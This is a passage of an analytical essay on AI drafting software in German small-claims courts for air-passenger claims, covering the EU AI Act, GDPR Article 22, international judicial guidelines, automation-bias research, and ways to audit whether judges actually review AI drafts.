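Whether a program uses written rules or a language model makes little difference to the judge, who sees the same finished paragraph about the storm and is under the same pressure to leave it unchanged. Excluding rule-based programs makes sense as a response to opacity, because people can read the rules and find the faulty one, but it doesn't affect whether the judge opens the passenger's photograph. She may even trust a rule-based program that has behaved predictably for three years more than a language model with a reputation for fabrications.

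The boundary between AI and rule-based systems is also not always clear. The presidents count logic- and knowledge-based systems as AI, although people also program much of the content of those systems. If a court adds a language model that reads the claim and fills in the flight number, the assembler is no longer purely rule-based.

The second design, which the AI Act Service Desk describes, is a system for repetitive cases. It extracts facts and clusters similar files, searches for earlier decisions, and suggests text modules for the ruling. If it only extracted facts and clustered files, it could qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks. With all three functions, it is high-risk, because the provider has to assess the combined system and may not split it into harmless parts.

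OLGA is probably high-risk as a whole, because it goes beyond extracting data: its case groups come with proposed decisions, and it fills in templates. A reduced version that only reported the engine type and mileage might be exempt, and so free of the duties in Articles 14 and 27, even though one wrong mileage figure can decide whether a buyer receives anything.

The third design generates draft rulings. The Commission's examples include a system that drafts small-claims decisions from structured case data and legal templates. That system is high-risk, and no exception applies because the draft is so close to the decision. The Erding pilot closely resembles this example. FRAUKE probably falls in the same category, since point 8(a) also covers systems that draft parts of a judgment, particularly the reasons. Having the judge choose the outcome first, as FRAUKE does, would bring no legal advantage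 under the Act.

| Design | Probable status under the Act | How the message about the sick crew member could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text assembler with fixed rules | Outside the Act | The judge ticks "weather" and the program inserts the storm paragraph |
| Fact extraction only | In scope, but possibly exempt as preparatory | The program has no field for the cause of the delay |
| Extraction with case groups and templates | High-risk as a whole | The case lands in a group with a proposed dismissal |
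| Generator of draft rulings | High-risk, no exception | The draft adopts the airline's account |

Search tools are harder to classify. The Service Desk treats a program that finds rulings by keyword or general area of law as only a search engine, but considers one high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, picks the precedents and suggests how they apply. Kai, the Königs Wusterhausen program, could fall into either category, depending on what queries judges can run.

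After the judge has written her draft, a program may compare it with the file and list factual points that the draft leaves out. The Commission regards such a program as improving completed human work, and therefore exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve those points. In the Lisbon case, the program could list the airline's text message as missing from the judge's ruling.

### What Articles 14 and 27 require

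Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The deployer, here the court or the ministry that runs it, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

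Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so a judge who is aware of the bias may still sign drafts without checking them carefully. Article 14 calls for awareness but doesn't set a minimum rate for detecting errors or require anyone to measure that rate.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must generally verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system must record who they were. The Act requires nothing comparable for draft rulings, not even a second reader for a sample of files. A second reader for a sample would be affordable, although paying two judges to check every 250-euro claim would be unreasonable.

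High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and deployers must store them for at least six months. A log might show that a judge opened a draft at 10:02 and exported it at 10:03, which would raise doubts about her review if the file ran to 180 pages. But it might not show whether she looked at the photograph, because she would open that in the court's electronic file rather than in the drafting program.

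Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The presidents of the higher regional courts read this as a duty to show how the court will prevent violations of those rights. For a program that drafts rulings in passenger claims, the assessment should discuss the right to be heard and the danger that a judge overlooks a late submission.

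A court could fill in the part on oversight by writing that the judge checks every draft, since the article requires a description of the check but no evidence that it works. Still, someone has to think about the problem in advance and write down an answer, and the court must notify the supervising authority of the results. If the check later fails, critics can hold the court to that answer.

The Act's rules for the people affected may be more useful to the Lisbon passenger. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system has assisted in a decision about them, and Article 86 lets some of them ask for an explanation of the system's role. A passenger who learns that a program prepared her ruling from the statement of claim would know that the program had not used her reply.

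Training duties have become weaker. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They only have to take measures that support such knowledge. The German court presidents call for compulsory training.

### When a signature does not make the decision human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A court ruling plainly has legal effects, but a judge signs every ruling, so the dispute would be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

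In guidance from 2018, the European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement, such as a token signature. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A judge has the authority and competence, but if she never opens the file, she has not considered all the relevant data.

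In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms, kept the weighting secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

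The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as having made the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, but SCHUFA, not the bank, knew how the score was calculated.

There is a good argument that this reasoning could apply to a judge who nearly always signs the program's drafts. The Court looked at how much influence the score had in practice, even though someone else made the formal decision. If a judge signs every draft unread, the program determines the outcome at least as firmly as a low score determines a loan refusal.

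A bank that turns away nearly everyone with a low score is evidently following the score, but a judge who signs nearly every draft may be following the law, since the same legal outcome applies to nearly every passenger on the flight. Anyone who invoked *SCHUFA* against a court would therefore need evidence about what the judge does with the file.

The gap that concerned the Court is also smaller here, because the same institution runs the program and issues the ruling, so the passenger knows whom to ask. With FRAUKE, the judge chooses the result before the program writes anything, so it is hard to argue that the draft was the decision.

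The burden of proof could matter more than the wording of *SCHUFA*. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but it failed to convince the judges that this review was much more than symbolic. If German judges took the same approach to a drafting program, the court that used it would have to show that its review was real. That would come closer to a duty to prove individual review than anything in Article 14.

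Article 22 of the GDPR would be difficult to enforce. Data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so another court would have to rule on the complaint. Airlines and claim companies could not rely on Article 22, because it protects only natural persons. Germany could also pass a law that authorises automated decisions with safeguards, though the constitution's requirement of a human judge would limit what the law could allow.

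The realistic gain for a passenger would be information. Where Article 22 applies, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In a later case about an Austrian credit agency (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A German court might then have to tell the passenger which documents its program had used.

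### Proof of review in court guidelines

Courts and international bodies have also written guidelines, which are easier to change than legislation and could in principle be much more specific about how a judge should check a draft.

In their April 2026 paper, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) come closest to naming the danger when they warn that the human in the process must not be left with responsibility but no effective chance to decide. They say software must not set the judge's pace or determine how careful she has to be. They rule out AI that begins to prejudge the case by assessing evidence, applying legal rules to facts or exercising discretion. They also urge caution about draft decisions, because a draft can steer a judge's thinking even when she formally decides.

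Projects on the presidents' own list come very close to that red line. A draft judgment at Erding applies the compensation rules to the facts of a claim, at least provisionally. The presidents don't explain how a court could produce such a draft without crossing the line, and a strict reading would probably stop the pilot.

The presidents also want everyone to have access, in each case, to a review decision that a human makes and justifies individually. Individual reasons would be real, though not conclusive, evidence of review. But German law often lets judges omit their reasons in small claims, and the paper proposes no change to that. The seven requirements at the end of the paper cover areas such as governance, investment, common standards and training, and one of them rules out using AI to save on staff. None requires courts to record whether judges checked a draft or to measure how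 many errors they catch. Elsewhere, the presidents do recommend evaluating each pilot, ideally with researchers, and keeping logs even for systems that are not high-risk. They also caution against internal guidelines that put too much responsibility on the people who use the software.

The judiciary in England and Wales published a position statement in October 2026 under Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. According to Legal Cheek, it requires the responsible judge to have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge remains fully accountable for it. AI may not determine the outcome of a case. All oversight of new tools will go through a central steering group, and staff can raise concerns with it.

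This is a strict duty, but Legal Cheek's report mentions no record that would show whether a judge had fulfilled it. Birss himself used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and explained that he knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That check works for a summary of familiar law, but a judge who hasn't read the file can't tell that a summary of it leaves out a photograph.

In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for its district courts in July 2025. It bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decide cases, and requires courts to keep a detailed record of every use of an AI tool, including how a human verified the result. As written, the record requirement comes closest to proof of review. Its value depends on what judges write in the record, because an auditor could learn something from "checked against pages 12 and 31" but very little from "verified by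 the judge" repeated 400 times.

Resolution 615/2025 of Brazil's National Council of Justice allows judges to use generative AI as an aid, but they remain fully responsible for the ruling. They can choose whether to mention the AI in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Auditors can use this record to decide which rulings to examine, but they can't tell from it whether the judge read the file. Brazil also classes software that produces supporting texts for rulings as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The EU would probably class much the same software as high-risk.

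UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, are not binding and have to suit very different legal systems. Their principles include human oversight, accountability and auditability. Auditability lets outsiders examine how a system works and helps them find software errors, but judges using an auditable system can still approve every output without reviewing the individual case.

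| Rules | Who answers for the result | Record of the judge's review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider and deployer have separate duties | System logs, but no proof that she read the file |
| German court presidents | The judge alone decides and is responsible | Individual reasons in principle, no separate record |
| England and Wales | The judge is fully accountable | None reported |
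| Kerala | The judge | A note of how a human verified the output |
| Brazil | The judge is fully responsible | Automatic record of use, not of review |
| UNESCO | Courts and judges, under general principles | General call for auditability |

A rule that only assigns responsibility is still useful. Under it, a judge cannot excuse a mistake by blaming the program, and an appeal court or disciplinary body has a starting point. But responsibility works best when mistakes are discovered, and in passenger claims they seldom are. If nobody appeals or rereads the file, a judge who is fully accountable under the rule can go years without having to answer for a decision.

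### Does an oversight rule make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, objects to policies that rely on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that a human may override the machine, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He argues that people often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right.

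The second half of his objection is political. A government can adopt a faulty or controversial tool and reassure the public by promising human oversight. When something goes wrong, the judge or official at the end of the process takes the blame, and the people who bought the software escape it. The oversight rule then makes matters worse, because the tool might never have been approved without it.

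The survey by Chen and colleagues makes this worry plausible, since even minimal human review removed most of the public's objection. Article 27 also makes it plausible, because once the article takes effect as planned, a sentence about the judge's final check could help a weak system get put into use. The presidents' warning about mere bearers of responsibility is a milder version of this worry.

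One reply is that without an oversight rule, the software would seldom be banned. Judges in several countries already use chatbots, some with little encouragement, and a rule that makes them responsible for the result is better than no rule. German law also requires a human judge however good the program is, so a ministry could hardly drop human review and rely on testing alone. Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and meet data standards, which addresses faults in the tool before any judge sees it.

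The evidence on human performance is also too mixed to fully support Green's argument. The students in Los Angeles caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Oversight can work for some people and some tasks, so it would be wrong to assume that every such rule offers only the appearance of protection.

These replies are arguments for having an oversight rule, but not for adopting a program because it has one, and Green seems to be right on that point. He would keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before anyone uses the system. For Erding, that would mean testing how often judges catch wrong drafts, publishing the result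 and making wider use depend on it. The German presidents take a step in this direction by asking for extensive trials of any system that suggests legal consequences, but they don't specify what result would be bad enough to stop such a system.

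## Checks that could preserve scrutiny

If a judge misses an error in a draft, the parties may still catch it. They know their own case better than she does, and one of them loses money if the ruling is wrong. In most passenger claims, however, they can do little once she has signed the ruling.

### Appeals and complaints after the ruling

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Zuständigkeitsstreitwerts der Amtsgerichte* (2025) raised the amount that the losing side must have at stake to appeal as of right from more than 600 euros to more than 1,000 euros, starting in 2026. A single passenger's claim did not exceed the old limit either, so the change affects only people who sue together, whose claims the court adds up. A couple who lost 400 euros each could have appealed under the old limit but now cannot, while a family of three who lost the same amount each still can. The act also raised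 the limit for the simplified procedure of section 495a to 1,000 euros, so the couple's judge can set the procedure at her discretion. She may also omit the statement of facts because no appeal is open.

Below the limit, an appeal needs the local court's permission. The court grants it if the case raises a legal question of wider importance or if the case law needs clarifying. An overlooked photograph meets neither condition, and the judge who overlooked it also decides whether to allow the appeal.

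Even people who may appeal seldom gain from it. The case goes to the regional court, and the Universität Heidelberg teaching slides give the deadline as one month from service of the judgment. A passenger can sue in a local court without a lawyer but needs one in the regional court, as the Ministerium für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz Sachsen-Anhalt's *Bürgernahe und leistungsfähige Justiz in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) explains. According to an older Bundestag bill for the same increase to 1,000 euros, appeal costs usually far exceed such sums, so appealing is hardly worthwhile for anyone who has to bear the costs personally.

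The judges' association, the Deutscher Richterbund (2025), asked for higher appeal limits to relieve the courts. Higher limits are a reasonable way to save judges' time, but they weaken a check in the same small cases for which courts are developing drafting software.

The remaining remedy is a complaint under section 321a that a party was denied a hearing. It took its present form after the Federal Constitutional Court's plenary decision on the need for such a remedy within the ordinary courts (BVerfG, 2003). The text in the Bundestag papers allows the complaint only if no other remedy exists and the violation affected the outcome. If the complaint succeeds, the same court reopens the case.

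Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2016) held that this complaint covers only violations of the right to be heard. The Lisbon passenger could use it if the judge never considered her message about the sick crew member, but not if the judge read the message and wrongly believed that staff illness excuses an airline. The 2016 dispute was over 387.35 euros, so small claims do occasionally reach the highest civil court, but the claimant was a law firm that sued for its own fees and lost.

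### Cases in which somebody can object

A passenger who sues through a claim company has lawyers, and the airline has a legal department. June's *Transforming Passenger Lawsuit Handling with Case Automation*, a software vendor's account of its work for Lufthansa, describes a program that recognises the flight number, booking code and amount in each new lawsuit and adds the airline's own flight data. According to the vendor, collecting the evidence now typically takes about 20 minutes per case instead of days or weeks. An airline with such a system should notice when a ruling gives the wrong arrival time.

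An airline has no reason to point out a mistake in its favour. In the Lisbon case, the airline's crew records would probably prove the passenger right, but she has only a photograph of a text message. Her lawyer has to challenge the mistake, but a lawyer with 500 similar files may send the same reply in all of them.

Checks that rely on the parties can work in passenger claims, but the court has to find the errors itself when the defendant is absent. In the Los Angeles debt cases, few defendants respond, so usually nobody complains that the debt buyer has failed to prove it owns the debt. A German defendant can object to a default judgment within two weeks of service, according to Jura Online, but someone who ignored the lawsuit may well ignore the judgment too.

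### Deciding before the draft appears

A program can withhold its draft until the judge has read the file and entered her own result, such as "dismiss" or "400 euros". If the draft proposes a different result, she has to work out why. FRAUKE already requires the judge to enter the outcome first, but it produces no proposal to compare it with. At Erding, the change would mean that the judge decides before seeing the program's proposal.

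In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 online participants. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and it identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which required them to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table covers the questions on which the AI was wrong.

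| What participants saw | Chose the right ingredient to remove | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | does not apply |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 64% |
| One of the forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the wrong advice. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, they did no better than showing the suggestion immediately. The last column overstates strict over-reliance because it includes people who would have chosen the same wrong ingredient alone.

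The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. If the people who answered first did about as badly as the others, some of them must have had the right answer and then given it up. Participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. A judge who resents the extra step could enter any result just to get to the draft.

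A later test had more encouraging results for people who decided before seeing the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) examined decision support for medical emergencies, with a countdown clock and advice that appeared after a delay. When the advice was wrong, participants who had already chosen the correct answer kept it in 29 instances, and at most two switched to a wrong one. Among those who waited for the wrong advice before answering, six were right and six were wrong. However, participants chose whether to answer early, and those who did may have been more certain.

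The same test shows a drawback of deciding before seeing the advice. When the advice was correct, participants who had first chosen a wrong answer switched to the right one in 15 instances and ended up wrong in 51. People who hold on to their first answer resist good advice as well as bad. A court that uses drafts to correct judges' mistakes would lose some of that benefit if judges decided first.

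Deciding first also fails when the judge and the program make the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology practitioners estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI's figure. The closer the AI's figure was to their own first estimate, the more weight they gave it, even if both were wrong. In the Lisbon case, a judge who has entered "dismiss" because of the storm would then see a draft that also cites the storm, and would probably take this as confirmation.

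None of these participants were judges, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology paper, notes that such studies remain scarce even for medical experts. Researchers have started to adapt forcing designs to generated text, as in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but those experiments involve writing tasks that are still quite different from rulings.

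The main drawback for a court is the added reading time. A judge who has to decide before seeing the program's draft has to read the file, so the program saves her only the writing. But the court also gets a record of what she would have decided without the draft, which it needs to tell whether the draft changed anything. A court that does not have time for this in every case could require it in a random tenth of them.

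### Source links and contradictory files

OLGA already has source links, and the Los Angeles results support using them. They take little of the judge's time but don't show what the program left out. A program could partly make up for that by listing the documents in the file that its draft doesn't cite. The Lisbon passenger's photograph would be on that list, although a judge might stop reading the list if it contained twenty harmless attachments in every case.

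OLGA also leaves the classification to the judge when a file contains contradictory values. This rule is sensible because it makes the judge work on the files where the program is least reliable. Nobody has published how many wrong classifications it prevents. Judges may also come to assume that a file without a warning is in order.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 files are unusual, and the program leaves 120 files unclassified, including 40 of the unusual ones. The judge sees those 40 without a proposal. The other ten are among the 880 files that appear routine. She has less reason to look for unusual files there, because they make up only one in 88, compared with one in 20 of the original 1,000. The court would have to keep checking a sample of the 880.

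### A separate track for unusual cases

Courts could also put unusual cases in a separate queue, with more time for each and no prepared draft. The parties can often identify such a case better than a program can. The Lisbon passenger could write that the airline's 9:40 message contradicts its defence, and name the attachment. The payment order procedure already works similarly, because an objection takes the case out of the automated process. Under section 495a, a party can also insist on a hearing, which at least makes it likely that the judge will discuss the disputed point with someone.

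If parties could request the slower queue for free and without giving a reason, an airline that wanted to delay payment could request it in every case. The court could discourage this by requiring the party making the request to name a fact that distinguishes the passenger from the others on the flight.

Sending the unusual cases to a different judge would also raise a constitutional issue, because the program's classification would help determine who decides, and the constitution requires general rules to settle that in advance. It would be simpler to leave these cases with the same judge and credit her with more time for them.

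### Naming the decisive fact

A court could ask the judge to write, without the program's help, one line stating the fact that decides the case and the page where she found it. In a routine case, "Arrival 4 hours 10 minutes late, no defence raised, page 12" would be enough. In the Lisbon case, she would have to state what caused the delay and how she knew.

The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. Writing her own reasons may help a judge think, as the Supreme Court of Canada suggested, but requiring reasons did not remove racial differences in Kentucky's bail decisions. A tired judge can write "storm, page 8" by rote in forty cases. Even so, a later reader can check the sentence within seconds, and if it appears in the ruling, the passenger can see that her message is missing.

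The time required is moderate. Spending two minutes on each of Frankfurt's 19,374 passenger claims in 2025 would take about 650 hours, less than half a year's work for one judge. The total would be lower in practice because many suits end without a contested ruling.

### Telling the parties while they can still respond

The notice that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems would be more useful before the ruling than after it. The court could send both sides a page listing the facts the program extracted and the documents it processed, and give them a week to correct it. The Lisbon passenger would see that the program had recorded a storm as the cause and had not used her reply. Appellants in Stuttgart already receive something similar when the court announces that it intends to reject an appeal.

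This check seems promising for passenger claims because the person who knows about the omission sees it. How many errors the check would correct is unknown. It adds a week's delay and some extra letters to read, and claim companies with thousands of cases might leave most of the pages unopened.

A rule could let a party object to a particular fact the software extracted and require the judge to answer the objection herself. A right to object to the software altogether is harder to justify, because the judge would have to decide without a draft, and a hurried judge isn't necessarily more careful without one.

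### Keeping the saved hours in the court

The checks described so far all take time, so they need protection from budget cuts. *Man and machine* cites research in which people's responses to decision aids depend on their workload as well as their thinking style. If a ministry cuts posts as soon as drafting becomes faster, judges may well skip the page references and open fewer links.

The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts want budget rules and the law on judges' service to ensure that courts don't use AI to save on staff. A state could, for example, keep the number of minutes it credits for a passenger claim unchanged for three years after courts start using the software, and then lower it only if an audit found that errors had not increased.

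The Israeli experiment suggests that judges would make good use of the time that software saves, but the ministry would be paying for hours it can't show as savings. Local courts have also been responsible for disputes of up to 10,000 euros since January 2026, which the Deutscher Richterbund expected to bring them considerably more cases. Those cases may take up part of the saved time before anyone decides how to use it.

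### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A court that has adopted some of these checks still needs to find out whether they work. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, but courts can't interpret it alone. Let s again be the share of wrong drafts and d the detection rate. If she never changes a correct draft, then

override rate = s × d.

A court would see an override rate of 1 percent if the program got 10 of 1,000 drafts wrong and the judge caught all 10. It would see the same rate if the program got 100 wrong and the judge caught 10, but she would then sign 90 wrong rulings. A rate of zero could mean that every draft was correct or that the judge did not read them.

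Researchers studying other kinds of AI advice have had the same difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement with an AI doesn't show when users were right or how the advice affected them. Some studies therefore compare how accurate people are with AI advice and without it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. A court could use this comparison to find out whether the advice makes people more accurate, but someone has to establish the right answers first.

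### Rereading a random sample

A court can have a second judge decide a random sample of finished cases again. She should receive the file without the ruling or the draft, because either could influence her. When her result differs from the original, a third judge can settle which is right. Some differences will be reasonable disagreements about the evidence, and the court should count those separately from differences caused by overlooked documents.

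The sample has to be larger than many people would guess. If 1 percent of rulings are defective, the chance that a randomly chosen ruling is sound is 0.99, and the chance that n of them are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect, the court needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So it needs 299 files. With 100, it would have only a 63 percent chance of finding any defect. The calculation also assumes that the second judge recognises every defect she comes across. If she recognises only 80 percent of them, the number of files needed rises to 373.

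Finding a defect is easier than measuring how common defects are. If the court finds one defective file in a sample of 299, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2 percent. If it finds none, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. But at a court that issues 10,000 rulings a year, even a rate of half a percent would mean 50 wrong rulings.

The workload seems manageable. At the pace of the Los Angeles audit, with three readers each spending 14 minutes per file, 299 files would take about 210 hours of reading, though a contested passenger claim may take longer to read than an undefended debt case.

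### Separate samples for rare cases

A court learns very little about rare types of case from a random sample. Suppose one file in 200 involves an onward flight on the same ticket, like the one to Málaga. A sample of 299 would contain one or two such files on average, and would have a 22 percent chance of containing none. If the court gets 10 percent of these cases wrong, it needs to reread 29 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding an error. To collect 29 through random sampling, it would have to reread about 5,800 files.

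Picking out the files with onward flights and drawing 29 from them takes far less work. The court can do the same for files with photographs, late submissions or a claimant without a lawyer. When it calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its share of the caseload. Otherwise the extra files with onward flights would make the rate too high.

The court should pick out these groups by simple signs, such as the number of attachments or a submission that arrived after the defence, rather than rely on the drafting program. If the program can't recognise an onward booking, it will leave out the files it got wrong. The court still needs the general random sample, because it can't draw up a separate list for a kind of case that nobody has thought of.

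### Test files and logs

A court can measure the detection rate directly by planting known errors. Organisers remove the names from old files and attach drafts, some with deliberate errors. Judges then review the files in a simulated docket. The test files shouldn't go into the real docket, because judges would spend working hours on parties who don't exist and might stop trusting the files they receive.

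Making the planted errors rare enough is difficult. If a third of the drafts are wrong, the judges will become suspicious and the detection rate will be misleadingly high. At a realistic error rate of 1 percent, a test with 30 planted errors requires 3,000 files. Sixty judges could review 50 files each, which at four minutes per file would take each judge a little over three hours. If they caught 24 of the 30 errors, the measured detection rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 61 and 92 percent. The judges would also know they were being tested, so the result would be a better indication of what they can detect than of what they do detect in routine work.

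Logs of edits and review time record real work and cost almost nothing once the system is running. They are good for finding extreme cases, such as a judge who approves a very long file within a minute, but are otherwise hard to interpret. A judge with a short logged review time may have read the file on paper, and a high number of edits may reflect only changes to punctuation. Judges who learn that their review time is being measured can also leave a draft open without reading it. A court would do better to use the logs to choose additional files for rereading than to draw conclusions about a judge from them.

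### Monitoring and judicial independence

Judges have good reason to worry about this kind of measurement, because a superior who knows how long a judge spends on each draft and how often she departs from it could press her to work faster or to agree with the software more often. German law lets a court president admonish a slow judge within limits, but criticizing how she decided a particular case would be a much greater interference.

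The presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) see a tension between supervision by the executive and the separation of powers, and suggest that the judiciary set up bodies to supervise itself. They say that performance appraisals must not pressure anyone to use AI. They also ask courts to decide where log data are stored, who can access them and how long they are kept, but do not propose answers.

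| Who holds the data | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Can pay for corrections to the software | Controls budgets and posts |
| Court president | Knows the court and its caseload | Writes judges' appraisals |
| A body of judges | Best protects independence | May be lenient with colleagues |
| Outside researchers | Have no power over careers | Need access to confidential files |

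Combining the last two seems best. A body of judges would keep the list that links names to results, and researchers would analyse the files under pseudonyms and publish figures for whole courts. Each judge would see only her own results. The ministry would learn how many errors the system lets through, which is all it needs to decide whether to keep the software. A small court should publish its figures jointly with others, because combined figures for only three judges would reveal almost as much about each judge as individual results.

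An important drawback of this arrangement is that if a judge signs everything unread, her colleagues and superiors might never find out, and the parties in her cases would continue to be harmed. The rules could allow the body of judges to approach her in confidence when a reread sample shows repeated omissions. Opening disciplinary proceedings based on audit data would probably make judges resist the audit altogether, and without an audit the court would not learn about her either.

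An audit will also identify people who lost cases they should have won. Their rulings are final, but the two-week period for a hearing complaint starts only when they learn of the violation. If the auditors told the Lisbon passenger that the judge had overlooked her photograph, she could still complain, provided no more than a year had passed since she was notified of the ruling. A court that wants its audit to help such people therefore has to reread the files within months.
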